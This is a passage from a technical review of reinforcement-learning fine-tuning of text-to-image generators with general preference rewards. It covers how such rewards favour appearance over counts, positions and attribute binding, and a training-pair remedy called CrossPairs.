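*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used online reinforcement learning to raise Stable Diffusion 1.5's score on ImageReward, a general preference reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Each run used 20,000 generated images and a single prompt, which asked for a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, four wolves in a park, or a dog on the moon. ImageReward scores rose on all four prompts, and the tuned model's sample images showed more wolves than the original's, which had too few.

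Fan and colleagues tested transfer by changing the nouns in the prompts, for example from four wolves to four birds, and from a green rabbit to a green cat. They report that the tuned models did better than the original on several of these prompts, but they show only sample images, without scores. They also tuned on larger sets of 104 and 183 prompts. Average ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on the first set and from 0.13 to 0.58 on the second. Both gains were measured on the training prompts, using the reward that training maximised, so they are weak evidence of whether the generator had learned to count.

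In the same study, ImageReward matched people's judgements of images for simple prompts less often on counting than on colour. Given two images, it gave the higher score to the one people had accepted 73.7% of the time for counting and 86.1% for colour, where guessing would give 50%.

Neither experiment tested spatial relations. Lee and colleagues varied the background, and what Fan and colleagues call "location" is also a background, such as the moon. Putting a dog on the moon doesn't require the generator to place one object relative to another.

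Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *ReNO* that some tuning experiments used fewer than 50 prompts, and that their results might not carry over to complex compositional prompts. They instead left the generator unchanged and adjusted the starting noise for each image. Using one-step generators, they followed the gradient of a weighted sum of ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score for up to 50 iterations. This took 20 to 50 seconds per image and raised scores on T2I-CompBench and GenEval, by more than 20% in some cases. General rewards can therefore guide a search for a better image for a given prompt, at least when combined with a CLIP score. A tuned generator has the harder task of getting new prompts right without a search.

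Later studies make transfer easier to see by tuning on thousands of varied prompts, testing on a benchmark that scores each skill separately and, in the best case, repeating each training run.

### Five methods at the same reward

The most informative of these studies is *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues, November 2026), which tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on either PickScore or HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2. The training prompts came from the datasets behind those two reward models, so they were real and varied requests, not templates about colours and counts. Each run lasted 300 updates with 64 generated images per update, or 19,200 images in all.

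They compared five methods, all of which use the reward model's gradient but differ in how they pass it back to the noisy stages of generation:

- DRaFT-LV sends the gradient through the last denoising step only, and averages it over several noisy copies of the image.
- Adjoint Matching works backwards along the whole denoising path to estimate how a change at each stage would have affected the reward.
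- VGG-Flow makes a cheap one-step estimate of the right direction and trains an additional network to correct it.
- Reward Score Matching (RSM) takes the gradient at the finished image and applies it unchanged at the noisy stages that the generator passed through.
- SERF, the new method, also takes the gradient at the finished image, but then adds fresh noise to that image and applies the gradient there.

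SERF's training target is simple:

target velocity = original model's velocity + reward gradient at the finished image

Here the velocity points from the noise towards the image, and a constant sets the strength of the reward. The original velocity keeps the model close to its original behaviour, much as the penalty for drifting does, while the gradient moves it towards images with higher scores.

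To compare the methods fairly, at similar gains in reward, Passaro and colleagues saved each model every 20 updates and chose the version closest to a target score. For PickScore the target was 23.45, up from 21.54 before tuning, and all five methods came within 0.15 of it. For HPSv2.1, four methods reached the target, but Adjoint Matching fell well short.

They then tested the chosen models on 200 GenEval prompts, with 16 images per prompt and three training runs per method. The tuning had used no GenEval prompts or scores. The table shows the untuned model's accuracy in per cent and, below it, the change in percentage points after tuning, averaged over the three runs.

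| Reward and method | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 78.8 | 49.3 | 78.0 | 22.7 | 51.9 | 63.3 |
| PickScore, Adjoint Matching | +9.6 | +11.1 | +8.0 | +4.5 | +11.9 | +7.4 |
| PickScore, SERF | +6.6 | +7.7 | +4.6 | +4.7 | +9.8 | +5.7 |
| PickScore, RSM | −0.5 | +3.3 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +3.6 | +1.5 |
| PickScore, VGG-Flow | −3.9 | +2.8 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
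| PickScore, DRaFT-LV | −3.6 | +3.0 | −19.2 | −4.5 | −18.8 | −7.2 |
| HPSv2.1, SERF | +6.0 | +6.6 | +2.5 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +4.0 |
| HPSv2.1, RSM | −2.9 | +1.7 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| HPSv2.1, VGG-Flow | −2.6 | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −3.9 | −0.6 |
| HPSv2.1, Adjoint Matching | +0.1 | −1.0 | −6.0 | +0.5 | −6.8 | −2.6 |
| HPSv2.1, DRaFT-LV | +2.6 | +5.1 | −17.8 | +0.6 | −7.7 | −2.8 |

After PickScore tuning, the five models have almost the same PickScore, but their overall scores range from 56.1% to 70.8%. After HPSv2.1 tuning, the overall scores range from 60.5% to 67.4%. A generator's gain in reward is therefore a very weak indicator of whether it got better at composition.

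Checking against other preference models doesn't solve this, because their scores can also rise while compositional accuracy falls. On held-out prompts, the model tuned on PickScore with DRaFT-LV improved on PickScore and on two preference models it hadn't trained on, HPSv2 (from 0.293 to 0.323) and ImageReward (from 0.97 to 1.04). CLIPScore, the fourth score, fell. The model also lost 7 points on GenEval and nearly 19 on attribute binding.

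Counting improves most consistently, with nine of the ten combinations scoring above the untuned model. Colour and attribute binding vary much more. Adjoint Matching improved binding by 12 points with PickScore and reduced it by 7 with HPSv2.1. The 7-point drop is uncertain because the standard deviation across the three training runs was almost 10 points, but that much variation is also a problem for anyone who can train only once.

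Position accuracy barely improved, with six of the ten combinations gaining 1.2 points or less and the best gaining 4.7. Position also had the lowest starting accuracy, and the formula for the ideal tuned model predicts smaller gains where the original model rarely succeeds. Comparing the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) roughly allows for this. If correct images outscored incorrect ones by the same margin in every category, the formula would multiply the odds by about the same factor in each. With PickScore and Adjoint Matching, the odds doubled for two objects and rose by 64% for binding and 57% for counting, but by only 27% for position. The low starting accuracy therefore probably doesn't fully explain the small gains, and PickScore may raise its score less for a correct position than for a correct colour or number.

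With the rewritten prompts from *PE-OPSD*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 60.3% on position without any tuning, while the best tuned model here reached 27.4%. Preference tuning brought out only a small part of the generator's existing ability to position objects correctly when given a better description.

Some of the improvement may also come from GenEval's judge. In the audit by Kamath and colleagues, the judge scored Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a bigger version of the same generator, about 7 points lower than people did. That gap is as large as the biggest overall gain in the table. If tuning makes objects cleaner and easier for the detector to recognise, the score can rise without any change in what the picture contains. The large losses are also hard to interpret, because DRaFT-LV often produced unnatural images, which the detector or the colour check may have misread. Only human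 ratings could show how much of the gains and losses is real.

Adjoint Matching with PickScore gave the strongest result, but it also reduced the variety among images for the same prompt by more than half, from 0.128 to 0.059 on a measure of visual distance. SERF kept more variety (0.095) and reached a comparable PickScore with about an eighth of the training compute, but gained somewhat less on GenEval.

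### Opposite effects from the same rewards

All five of those methods rely on gradients. DPO and GRPO, which are more common in recent work, need only a ranking or a score. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two under several rewards, using the autoregressive model Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro produces an image one small coded piece at a time, much as a language model produces words. The probability of an image is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so DPO can use its original loss without the approximations that diffusion models require.

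GRPO and DPO used the same 5,600 training prompts from T2I-CompBench. The eight categories in the extended version of the benchmark have 5,600 training prompts in total, so the prompts probably included counting. For GRPO, the generator made groups of four images throughout training. For DPO, it made four images per prompt once, before training, and the images with the highest and lowest rewards formed a pair. The two methods took similar amounts of computing time.

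The five rewards were HPS, ImageReward, UnifiedReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge finished images, and T2I-CompBench's own scorers. The last is a direct check, so it is a useful comparison for the other four. Every reward substantially raised the model's average over six T2I-CompBench categories, from 38.6 before tuning to between 48.0 and 53.1 with GRPO and between 53.9 and 57.8 with DPO.

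Under DPO, the general rewards did almost as well as the benchmark's own scorers on colour. The colour score rose from 63.3 to 85.3 with HPS and to 87.8 with the benchmark's scorers. The difference was much larger for spatial relations, where the score rose from 20.2 to 25.3 with HPS, 30.4 with UnifiedReward, 34.7 with ImageReward and 40.8 with the direct check. This again suggests that general rewards are less sensitive to position than to colour.

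Tong and colleagues then tested four of the five rewards on GenEval, whose prompts are shorter and more uniform. The table shows changes from the untuned model in percentage points.

| Reward | Method | Counting | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model (accuracy, %) | – | 54.4 | 76.3 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| HPS | GRPO | +6.3 | +2.5 | −0.5 | +1.1 |
| HPS | DPO | −6.3 | −9.0 | +6.8 | −0.7 |
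| ImageReward | GRPO | +8.1 | +4.3 | −4.0 | +1.2 |
| ImageReward | DPO | −10.9 | −5.0 | +5.8 | −0.4 |
| UnifiedReward | GRPO | +7.1 | +5.8 | +4.0 | +3.0 |
| UnifiedReward | DPO | +1.3 | −1.0 | +7.0 | +2.0 |
| T2I-CompBench scorers | GRPO | +3.8 | +3.3 | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| T2I-CompBench scorers | DPO | −2.4 | −1.0 | +6.8 | +0.8 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that DPO is better on prompts like those in training and that GRPO generalises better. GRPO's overall lead on GenEval is between 0.6 and 1.9 points, which is close to the variation that Ghosh and colleagues found between random seeds. The two methods differ much more clearly on individual skills. GRPO improved counting and position under every reward but had mixed effects on binding. DPO improved binding and lowered position under every reward, and it lowered counting under three of the four.

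Individual entries in the table are uncertain. At GenEval's usual four images per prompt, each counting score comes from 320 images, and the difference between two such scores would vary by about 4 points by chance. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, which is the same for all four rewards. GRPO beat DPO on counting by 5.8 to 19.1 points and on position by 4.3 to 11.5, while DPO beat GRPO on attribute binding by 3.0 to 9.8.

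Under DPO, gains in position on T2I-CompBench didn't carry over to GenEval. With T2I-CompBench's own scorers as the reward, its spatial score doubled, while position accuracy on GenEval fell by a point. With HPS as the reward, the spatial score rose by 5 points and position accuracy fell by 9. GenEval's accuracy fell even though its prompts are the easier of the two sets.

The training schedule mattered about as much as the choice of reward. With HPS and DPO, Tong and colleagues also tried doubling the number of training prompts, using new ones GPT-4o wrote in the same categories. Position accuracy on GenEval recovered from 67.3% to 77.0%, just above the untuned model, but counting stayed below its starting level. When they instead collected new pairs from the updated generator and trained again, counting rose from 48.1% to 57.8% over three rounds, while position never got above 69%. GRPO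 improved with twice as many prompts but not with three times as many, when its position accuracy dropped to 73.8%. These are apparently single runs, so the exact figures may not repeat. Still, testing only one of these schedules could have led to the opposite conclusion about how HPS affects counting or position.

### A weaker generator and a mixed reward

In *AR-GRPO*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined a general reward with others to tune LlamaGen-XL, a small autoregressive generator with 775 million parameters. They summed CLIP and HPSv2 scores for how well the image matched the prompt, an automatic image-quality score, and a vision-language model's rating of realism. The training prompts were ordinary image captions.

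GenEval's overall score rose from 30.6% to 32.4%. Counting went from 19.7% to 22.8% and colour from 55.0% to 59.3%, but two objects stayed at 26.3%, position at about 4% and attribute binding at about 3%. This fits the expectation that tuning can do little for skills the original model almost never shows. With eight images in a group and a 3% success rate, nearly four groups in five would contain no image with correct binding for training to reinforce.

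Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the realism rating, the model had the best HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward scores of any version on DrawBench, a separate set of test prompts. Its GenEval score was 26.0%, below the untuned model's. As with DRaFT-LV, every preference score rose while accuracy on compositional prompts fell. Because the reward mixes several components, we can't say how much HPSv2 contributed to either result.

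### Is the reward or the method responsible?

These results may mean that general rewards help generators follow prompts quite broadly, and that the failures come from poor tuning methods. SERF supports this reading, since it improved every GenEval category under both rewards without training on such prompts. Alternatively, the rewards may be barely sensitive to counts and positions, in which case any gains are small side effects that may disappear with a different tuning method.

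An experiment that leaves the generator unchanged helps separate the two. Tong and colleagues had Janus-Pro generate four candidates for each GenEval prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. The overall score rose from 78.0% to 82.1% with HPS, 82.4% with ImageReward and 84.5% with UnifiedReward. The table's column headings for the separate skills appear to be in the wrong order, but apart from the single-object column, only one column has scores that fit the number of counting images. If that column is counting, the counting score rose from 54.4% to about 70% with HPS and ImageReward and to 75% with UnifiedReward.

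So these rewards tend to score images with the right number of objects higher, at least for short prompts and counts up to four. That makes the DPO results more surprising. Selecting among finished images with ImageReward improved counting by 15 points, yet DPO with pairs chosen by the same reward lowered it by 11. Either ImageReward's scores reflected the count much less well on the T2I-CompBench prompts used for training, or DPO failed to transfer that signal to the generator. GRPO with the same reward improved counting by 8 points, about half the gain from selection.

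Tong and colleagues also note that the reward models rank in the same order whether they are used to select images or to guide tuning, with UnifiedReward first. They suggest that a reward model that generalizes better to new prompts will also produce a generator that does. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because there are only three reward models, and two of them, HPS and ImageReward, are nearly tied.

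The second reading is therefore too strong for counting objects in simple prompts, where the rewards contain useful information that some methods exploit. But it is the better guide to the result of a particular tuning run. Half of the ten combinations that Passaro and colleagues tested ended with worse attribute binding than the untuned model, and the reward scores would not have identified them. Even the favourable results for position are small, probably because of how people's preferences are turned into a single score.

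Neither study tested its tuned generators on prompts as long as those in GenEval 2, but a rough calculation can estimate how they would perform. If a prompt combined one counting task, one binding task and one position task of GenEval's difficulty, and success on each were independent, multiplying the accuracies would give the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium a 5.8% chance of getting all three right. After PickScore tuning, the chance would be 10.5% with Adjoint Matching, 9.7% with SERF, 7.0% with RSM, 6.3% with VGG-Flow and 3.2% with DRaFT-LV. Position would be the main obstacle. If Adjoint Matching's model always placed objects correctly, its chance of success would rise to almost 39%.

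## Why do general preference rewards say so little about these properties?

A general preference reward mostly reflects how good a picture looks, because the choices it learns from often depend on looks. The two pictures in a training pair usually differ in style, sharpness and anatomy as well as content, so a reward model can predict many choices while making little use of the prompt. Training on such pairs also weakens a vision-language model's ability to interpret a picture, and group-based tuning then mixes the remaining signal with differences in appearance. A reward model trained partly on another kind of pair does better, which supports this explanation, although some of the evidence remains unexplained.

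### What a preference pair can teach

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, split the reward r(x, c) for an image x and a prompt c into two parts:

a(x) = the average of r(x, c) over all prompts c

m(x, c) = r(x, c) − a(x)

The image-only part, a, covers whatever raises an image's score under any prompt, such as good lighting. The remainder, m, depends on how the image and the prompt fit together. In an ordinary training pair, a winner w and a loser l share one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between their scores:

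r(w, c) − r(l, c) = [a(w) − a(l)] + [m(w, c) − m(l, c)]

If the preferred image is both sharper and more accurate, the reward model can lower the loss by learning to reward sharpness, accuracy, or both. The loss formula doesn't favour accuracy. Sharpness is probably easier to learn, since it looks much the same under every prompt.

The size of the gradient makes this worse. For each pair, the gradient is proportional to 1 − sigmoid(d), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when the winner leads by three points. Once the model gives the winner a three-point lead for its looks, the pair contributes only a tenth as much to learning about content as it would with equal scores. The most useful pairs are the ones where a plainer picture wins because its content is right. If the model wrongly scores that picture three points lower,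 the factor is 0.95.

The annotation guides remove many of those pairs. For the prompt "a cat with two horns on its head", the HPSv2 guide ranks a picture with elf ears instead of horns first, because the other picture is blurred and badly distorted. It tells annotators to rely more on the prompt only when two pictures look about equally good. The ImageReward guide says that fidelity and harmlessness matter more than fit to the prompt in most cases, but it makes an exception for an image that clearly fits better and is only slightly worse otherwise.

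Paired images in these datasets often look very different. Each HPSv2 pair combines images from two different generators, or a generated image with a real photograph. The Pick-a-Pic pairs behind PickScore come from several versions of Stable Diffusion with different guidance scales. The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers the denoising, and it also changes the look of the picture. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred one of their generators to another, and a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3. A reward model can therefore predict some choices just by recognising the look of a generator or a setting. They also found that PickScore often chose prettier images than plain CLIP did, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt".

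Visible flaws also strongly affect which image people prefer. In the ImageReward data, annotators marked 21% of the images as having body problems, such as distorted or missing limbs. If one image has a malformed hand and the other has one more bird than the prompt specifies, people may well choose the one with the extra bird.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that HPSv2 learned mainly from the images. When parts of both CLIP encoders were trained, it predicted 83.3% of people's choices. Freezing the text encoder lowered this only to 82.9%, but freezing the image encoder lowered it to 78.4%. HPSv2 still uses the prompt when the text encoder is frozen, but predicting people's choices evidently required little improvement in how the model encodes prompts.

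### Attractive faces

Experiments on faces show how much a reward score can depend on the image alone. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, took 100 face images and used an editing network to change one of 40 attributes at a time, such as hair colour or attractiveness. They scored the resulting 16,000 images with the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS, another preference model (0.49). For ImageReward it ranked fourth, at 0.30. CLIP, which has no preference training, showed no such pattern. The correlation persisted even with an empty caption.

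This preference can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, the method that adjusts the starting noise, to raise the HPSv2.1 score of images that PixArt-α generated from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, while an automatic measure of attractiveness, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

The bias probably starts with the people who make the choices. In the same study, 47 participants ranked faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, they tended to give higher ranks to faces they found attractive, even when the instructions asked only about image fidelity. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar problem in art, where reward models penalised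 images that faithfully followed prompts for unconventional styles.

Attractiveness is an unusually strong cue, and a picture of four giraffes may contain nothing comparable. But the same mechanism applies whenever the better-looking picture has the wrong content.

### How many training prompts are compositional?

If many prompts depended on a count or a position, annotators would have more reason to check it, and pairs that differ in looks would matter less. The published breakdowns don't show how many prompts do. Xu and colleagues sorted the ImageReward prompts by topic. People (3,360) and arts (2,407) make up 65% of them, followed by outdoor scenes (1,189). A prompt about people can include an exact number, but typical examples from the dataset describe a portrait in a certain style.

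The HPSv2 training set has 107,515 prompts. About a quarter are captions of COCO photographs, such as "a pair of skis standing up against a gate", which often contain a simple relation. The rest are user prompts that ChatGPT shortened to one sentence and sorted by style. One shortened prompt reads "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis." For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues kept most of these prompts and added captions of real photographs and prompts from Midjourney users. For Pick-a-Pic, users wrote whatever they liked. Wu and colleagues found that prompts repeated more than 50 times account for 35% of its comparisons but less than 5% of its distinct prompts.

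The share of compositional prompts is unknown for all four datasets. Prompts with several exact requirements are probably rare, since none of the datasets was designed to include them.

The scarcity begins in pretraining. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that counts and spatial relations are both rare in the captions of LAION-2B, a very large collection of web images. HPSv2 starts from a CLIP network pretrained on the same collection. Generators pretrained on such captions also have few examples to learn from, so some of their mistakes would probably persist even with a better reward.

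### One image, two captions

Even with ideal pairs, a reward model must be able to detect whether the content is right. Su and colleagues tested this by having the reward model score the same image with a correct caption and with a wrong one. The model passes if the correct caption gets the higher score, and random guessing would pass 50% of the time. Because the image is the same, its beauty can't affect the result.

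They converted several existing tests to this format. Winoground uses captions that contain the same words in a different order. WhatsUp tests positions, such as whether one object is above another. The counting part of CV-Bench covers the number of objects in a picture. The average in the table also includes a second position test, a second counting test and three sets of captions with an object or attribute added, replaced or swapped. The first column shows how often each model predicts people's choices in the ImageReward test set. All figures are percentages.

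| Model | People's choices | Average of eight tests | Winoground | WhatsUp (position) | CV-Bench (counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

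The older reward models score close to chance on position and on Winoground, which fits the small gains in position from tuning on them. They do much better when the wrong caption mentions an extra object or attribute, with accuracies between 82% and 96%. For the models built on CLIP, part of the weakness comes from CLIP itself, which *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes as insensitive to word order when it compares text with images.

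However, the test may underrate these models. Preference training compares images only under the same prompt, so adding five points to the score of every image for one prompt wouldn't change the loss. A reward model could rank any two images correctly for both "a cup on a table" and "a cup under a table", and still score one caption higher whatever the image shows. It would then fail half of these tests, even though it would choose well between images.

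HPSv3 does better on most of the tests, but still far worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues name as its base model. Qwen gets 83.4% on Winoground without any preference training, while HPSv3 gets 66.9%. HPSv3 also scores 11 points lower than Qwen on WhatsUp and 17 to 24 points lower on the tests with altered objects and attributes, but it predicts people's choices 10 points better. Ma and colleagues say the base model is Qwen2-VL, the previous version. If they are right, some of the gap may come from differences between the two Qwen versions.

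Su and colleagues avoided that problem with a controlled experiment, in which they trained Qwen3-2B, a smaller vision-language model, on the ImageReward pairs alone. Its accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its average on the eight tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The largest drop was on WhatsUp, from 91.2% to 73.2%. A different model, SmolVLM2, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. Preference training therefore seems to damage abilities that the base model has.

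A stronger base model also doesn't guarantee a useful reward. Ban and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone, using 10,000 prompts from real users. After 1,000 steps, the HPSv3 score on held-out prompts rose by 33%, but the share of checklist questions that the images satisfied fell by about 14% of its starting value. Tuning FLUX.1-dev on PickScore alone lowered the share by 1.1%. In a separate test, the checklist judge agreed with a human annotator on about 92% of questions, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the larger drop unless the tuned images were unusually hard to judge.

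### Attempts to prevent the loss

If preference training overwrites useful abilities, gentler training might preserve them. Su and colleagues tried three approaches with Qwen3-2B and the ImageReward pairs.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, which limits how far the model can change. Models trained with LoRA kept slightly more of the visual ability than fully trained ones but predicted people's choices less well. Using smaller matrices, or training only the last four layers, strengthened both effects. None of these versions came close to the base model on the visual tests. Early checkpoints did worse on these tests than later ones, so the damage doesn't come simply from training for too long.

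Weight merging averages the weights of the trained model with those of the base model. It has often combined the strengths of both elsewhere, but here the merged models scored below a straight line drawn between the two original models' scores on the visual tests. Mixtures that were mostly base model did especially badly. The fully trained model was still the best at predicting people's choices.

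The most promising of the three was calibration. It scores an image by the probability that the model answers "yes" to "Is this a good image of" the prompt, rather than by a new output added for the reward. Training then adjusts this probability to match people's choices. The model's visual ability stayed near the base model's level at first and declined only mildly, but its accuracy on people's choices was about 2 points lower than with the standard method. That may be a good trade for someone who cares mainly about counts and positions. Su and colleagues rejected calibration because they wanted a reward model that was good at both visual tasks and predicting people's choices.

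### Narrow scores and weak agreement

PickScore may be even less informative for today's better generators. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) scored 307,772 images from four strong open generators with both PickScore and GenEval 2. The generators' average PickScores were between 0.887 and 0.907, on a different scale from the scores around 22 mentioned earlier. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was between 0.045 and 0.048. For GenEval 2, the averages were between 0.734 and 0.829, and the coefficient was about four times as large, from 0.177 to 0.225.

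Yu and Lu conclude that PickScore is saturated and provides almost no signal for reinforcement learning. The narrow spread alone doesn't show this. Adding 1 to every PickScore would roughly halve the coefficient without changing the ranking of the images. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation within each group, so in a group of two images, scores of 0.90 and 0.91 give the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1.

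This division also amplifies noise. When all the images in a group have almost the same score, the gaps between them may be meaningless, but dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns them into a full-sized training signal. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage". The generator then learns from accidental differences, which encourages reward hacking. A narrow spread is therefore harmful mainly when the small differences don't reflect anything useful.

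The other measurement by Yu and Lu suggests that general preference rewards mostly don't track composition. They compared pairs of images made from the same prompt. Across the four generators, PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked the two images in the same order in 52.5% to 56.7% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. A reward that matched the GenEval 2 order for only 5% to 13% of pairs and ordered the rest at random would agree equally often.

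Some disagreement is unavoidable. When both images are completely correct, GenEval 2 gives them slightly different scores because its judge's confidence differs slightly between them, and there is no reason to expect PickScore to rank them in the same order. Agreement could be higher on pairs where only one image is correct. It was higher for ImageReward on Fan and colleagues' simple counting prompts, though the shorter prompts, older generators and different reward model could also have contributed.

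People's votes don't always follow correctness either, so predicting them better wouldn't fully solve the problem. Ban and colleagues compared 11 commercial generators on their checklists and on the public Arena leaderboard, where users vote for the image they prefer. Recraft V4 was 29th on the leaderboard but fourth of the 11 on the checklists, while HunyuanImage 3.0 was 15th and tenth. Ban and colleagues call the leaderboard a weak proxy for faithfulness to the prompt, though the rank correlation across the 11 systems is about 0.64. Votes may therefore be useful for identifying which generators are more accurate overall, but much less useful for comparing two images from the same generator.

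### One score for several faults

Even if a reward responds to correct content, differences in appearance can outweigh it within a group. Suppose that a generator makes four images for "a photo of four giraffes". Their appearance is worth 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 points. The first and last have the right number of giraffes, and the general reward adds 0.05 for that. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.09, which gives these advantages:

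| Image | Correct? | Appearance | General reward | Advantage | Direct check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.2 | 0.25 | −1.4 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | no | 0.5 | 0.50 | +1.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | no | 0.4 | 0.40 | +0.3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | yes | 0.3 | 0.35 | −0.3 | 1 | +1 |

Under the general reward, training makes both correct images less likely and both wrong ones more likely, even though the reward gives some credit for a correct count. Correctness would have to be worth more than 0.1 points for the last image to get a positive advantage, and more than 0.3 for the first. Training with the direct check makes both correct images more likely, whatever they look like.

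This is an unlucky group. In another, the correct images might also be the prettier ones. If we keep the four appearance scores and average over all six ways of choosing which two images are correct, the correct images' advantages are about 0.3 higher than the wrong ones'. With the direct check, the difference is always 2. The general reward therefore favours correct counts on average, but only about a seventh as strongly, and with a lot of noise from group to group. This may be why tuning on such rewards sometimes improves counting a little. If wrong images tend to look better, the general reward can favour wrong counts even on average.

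A single score also doesn't show what is wrong with an image. An image with the right objects in the wrong positions may get the same reward as one that is missing an object but is otherwise correct, so the generator receives the same signal for two different mistakes. Yu and Lu note that this problem isn't limited to preference models, because averaging GenEval 2's separate atom scores into one reward would hide the same information.

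### Pairs that share an image

If the pairs are a large part of the problem, changing them should help. Su and colleagues turned their caption test into training data, which they call CrossPairs. Each pair has one image, a right caption and a wrong caption. The difference between the scores is then

r(x, right) − r(x, wrong) = m(x, right) − m(x, wrong)

The image-only part a(x) appears in both scores and cancels, so the model can't lower the loss by preferring beautiful pictures.

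They built 37,444 such pairs from existing datasets with known answers. For counting, the wrong caption changes the true number by one. For positions, it replaces the relation with its opposite, such as "left" with "right". For attribute binding, it swaps the attributes of two objects. Most of the images are photographs or computer-rendered scenes. These pairs make up 24% of the training mix, and the rest are ordinary ImageReward pairs.

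A model could still learn to reject some wrong captions without using the image, because they describe something implausible, such as a table on top of a cup. The remainder m includes any such preference for certain captions.

The resulting reward model, again based on Qwen3-2B, predicted people's choices correctly 66.3% of the time, the same as the version without CrossPairs. Its average on the eight visual tests was 85.3%, almost the same as the base model's 85.4% and well above the 78.4% without CrossPairs. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 92.2% on WhatsUp and from 59.0% to 71.7% on CV-Bench counting. But it fell from 78.9% to 74.5% on the other position test, so the benefit for spatial relations isn't uniform.

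Those tests have the same format as the new training pairs. MJ-Bench is a more independent check because it compares two generated images for the same prompt, using human labels for which image fits better, so a preference for certain captions can't help. CrossPairs raised overall accuracy there from 62.4% to 68.0%, counting from 66.1% to 75.0%, and spatial relations from 67.1% to 75.0%. The reward model evidently learned something about images that carries over to its normal use.

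Most of the improvement came from including visual exercises, but the shared-image format of the pairs also helped. When Su and colleagues used the same datasets as ordinary question-answering exercises alongside the preference pairs, the average on the visual tests was 82.2%, about 3 points lower than with the shared-image format.

### Selection and tuning with the new reward

Su and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of 50 images for each GenEval prompt. The table shows the resulting accuracy in per cent for two fast generators, and each reward model's average on the eight visual tests. It also includes VQAScore, a reward with no preference training.

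| Reward model | Visual tests | SD-Turbo, best of 50 | FLUX.1-Schnell, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.2 | 57.3 | 75.7 |
| HPSv2 | 66.3 | 57.9 | 71.8 |
| PickScore | 63.8 | 60.0 | 71.6 |
| VQAScore | 79.2 | 61.1 | 75.3 |
| ImageReward | 68.5 | 61.2 | 74.9 |
| UnifiedReward | 77.2 | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| HPSv3 | 76.5 | 62.4 | 75.5 |
| With CrossPairs | 85.3 | 64.5 | 78.1 |

The model with CrossPairs scores highest on both generators, by a little over 2 points. With about 550 prompts and one selected image for each, a single score has a standard error of about 2 points. Comparisons between the reward models are more reliable than this error suggests, because they all chose from the same images, but small differences in the table still deserve little weight.

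On FLUX.1-Schnell, going from 4 to 50 candidate images raised accuracy from 70.1% to only 71.6% with PickScore, but from 71.8% to 78.1% with CrossPairs. The extra candidates often included a correct image, but PickScore rarely selected it.

The reinforcement learning experiment tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on ordinary user prompts from Pick-a-Pic and tested it on GenEval. With CrossPairs in the reward model's training data, accuracy reached 61.5% after 50 iterations. Without them, it fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. The two reward models had the same base, the same preference data and the same accuracy at predicting people's choices. The only difference was the 24% of pairs that shared an image, which makes this the strongest evidence that the usual pairs cause the problem. The gain also carried over from ordinary user prompts to GenEval's templates.

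On a sample of T2I-CompBench prompts, the CrossPairs reward again gave the best average, with its clearest lead in counting and spatial relations. An automatic aesthetic score was 6.42 both with and without CrossPairs, so the improvement didn't make the pictures noticeably less attractive.

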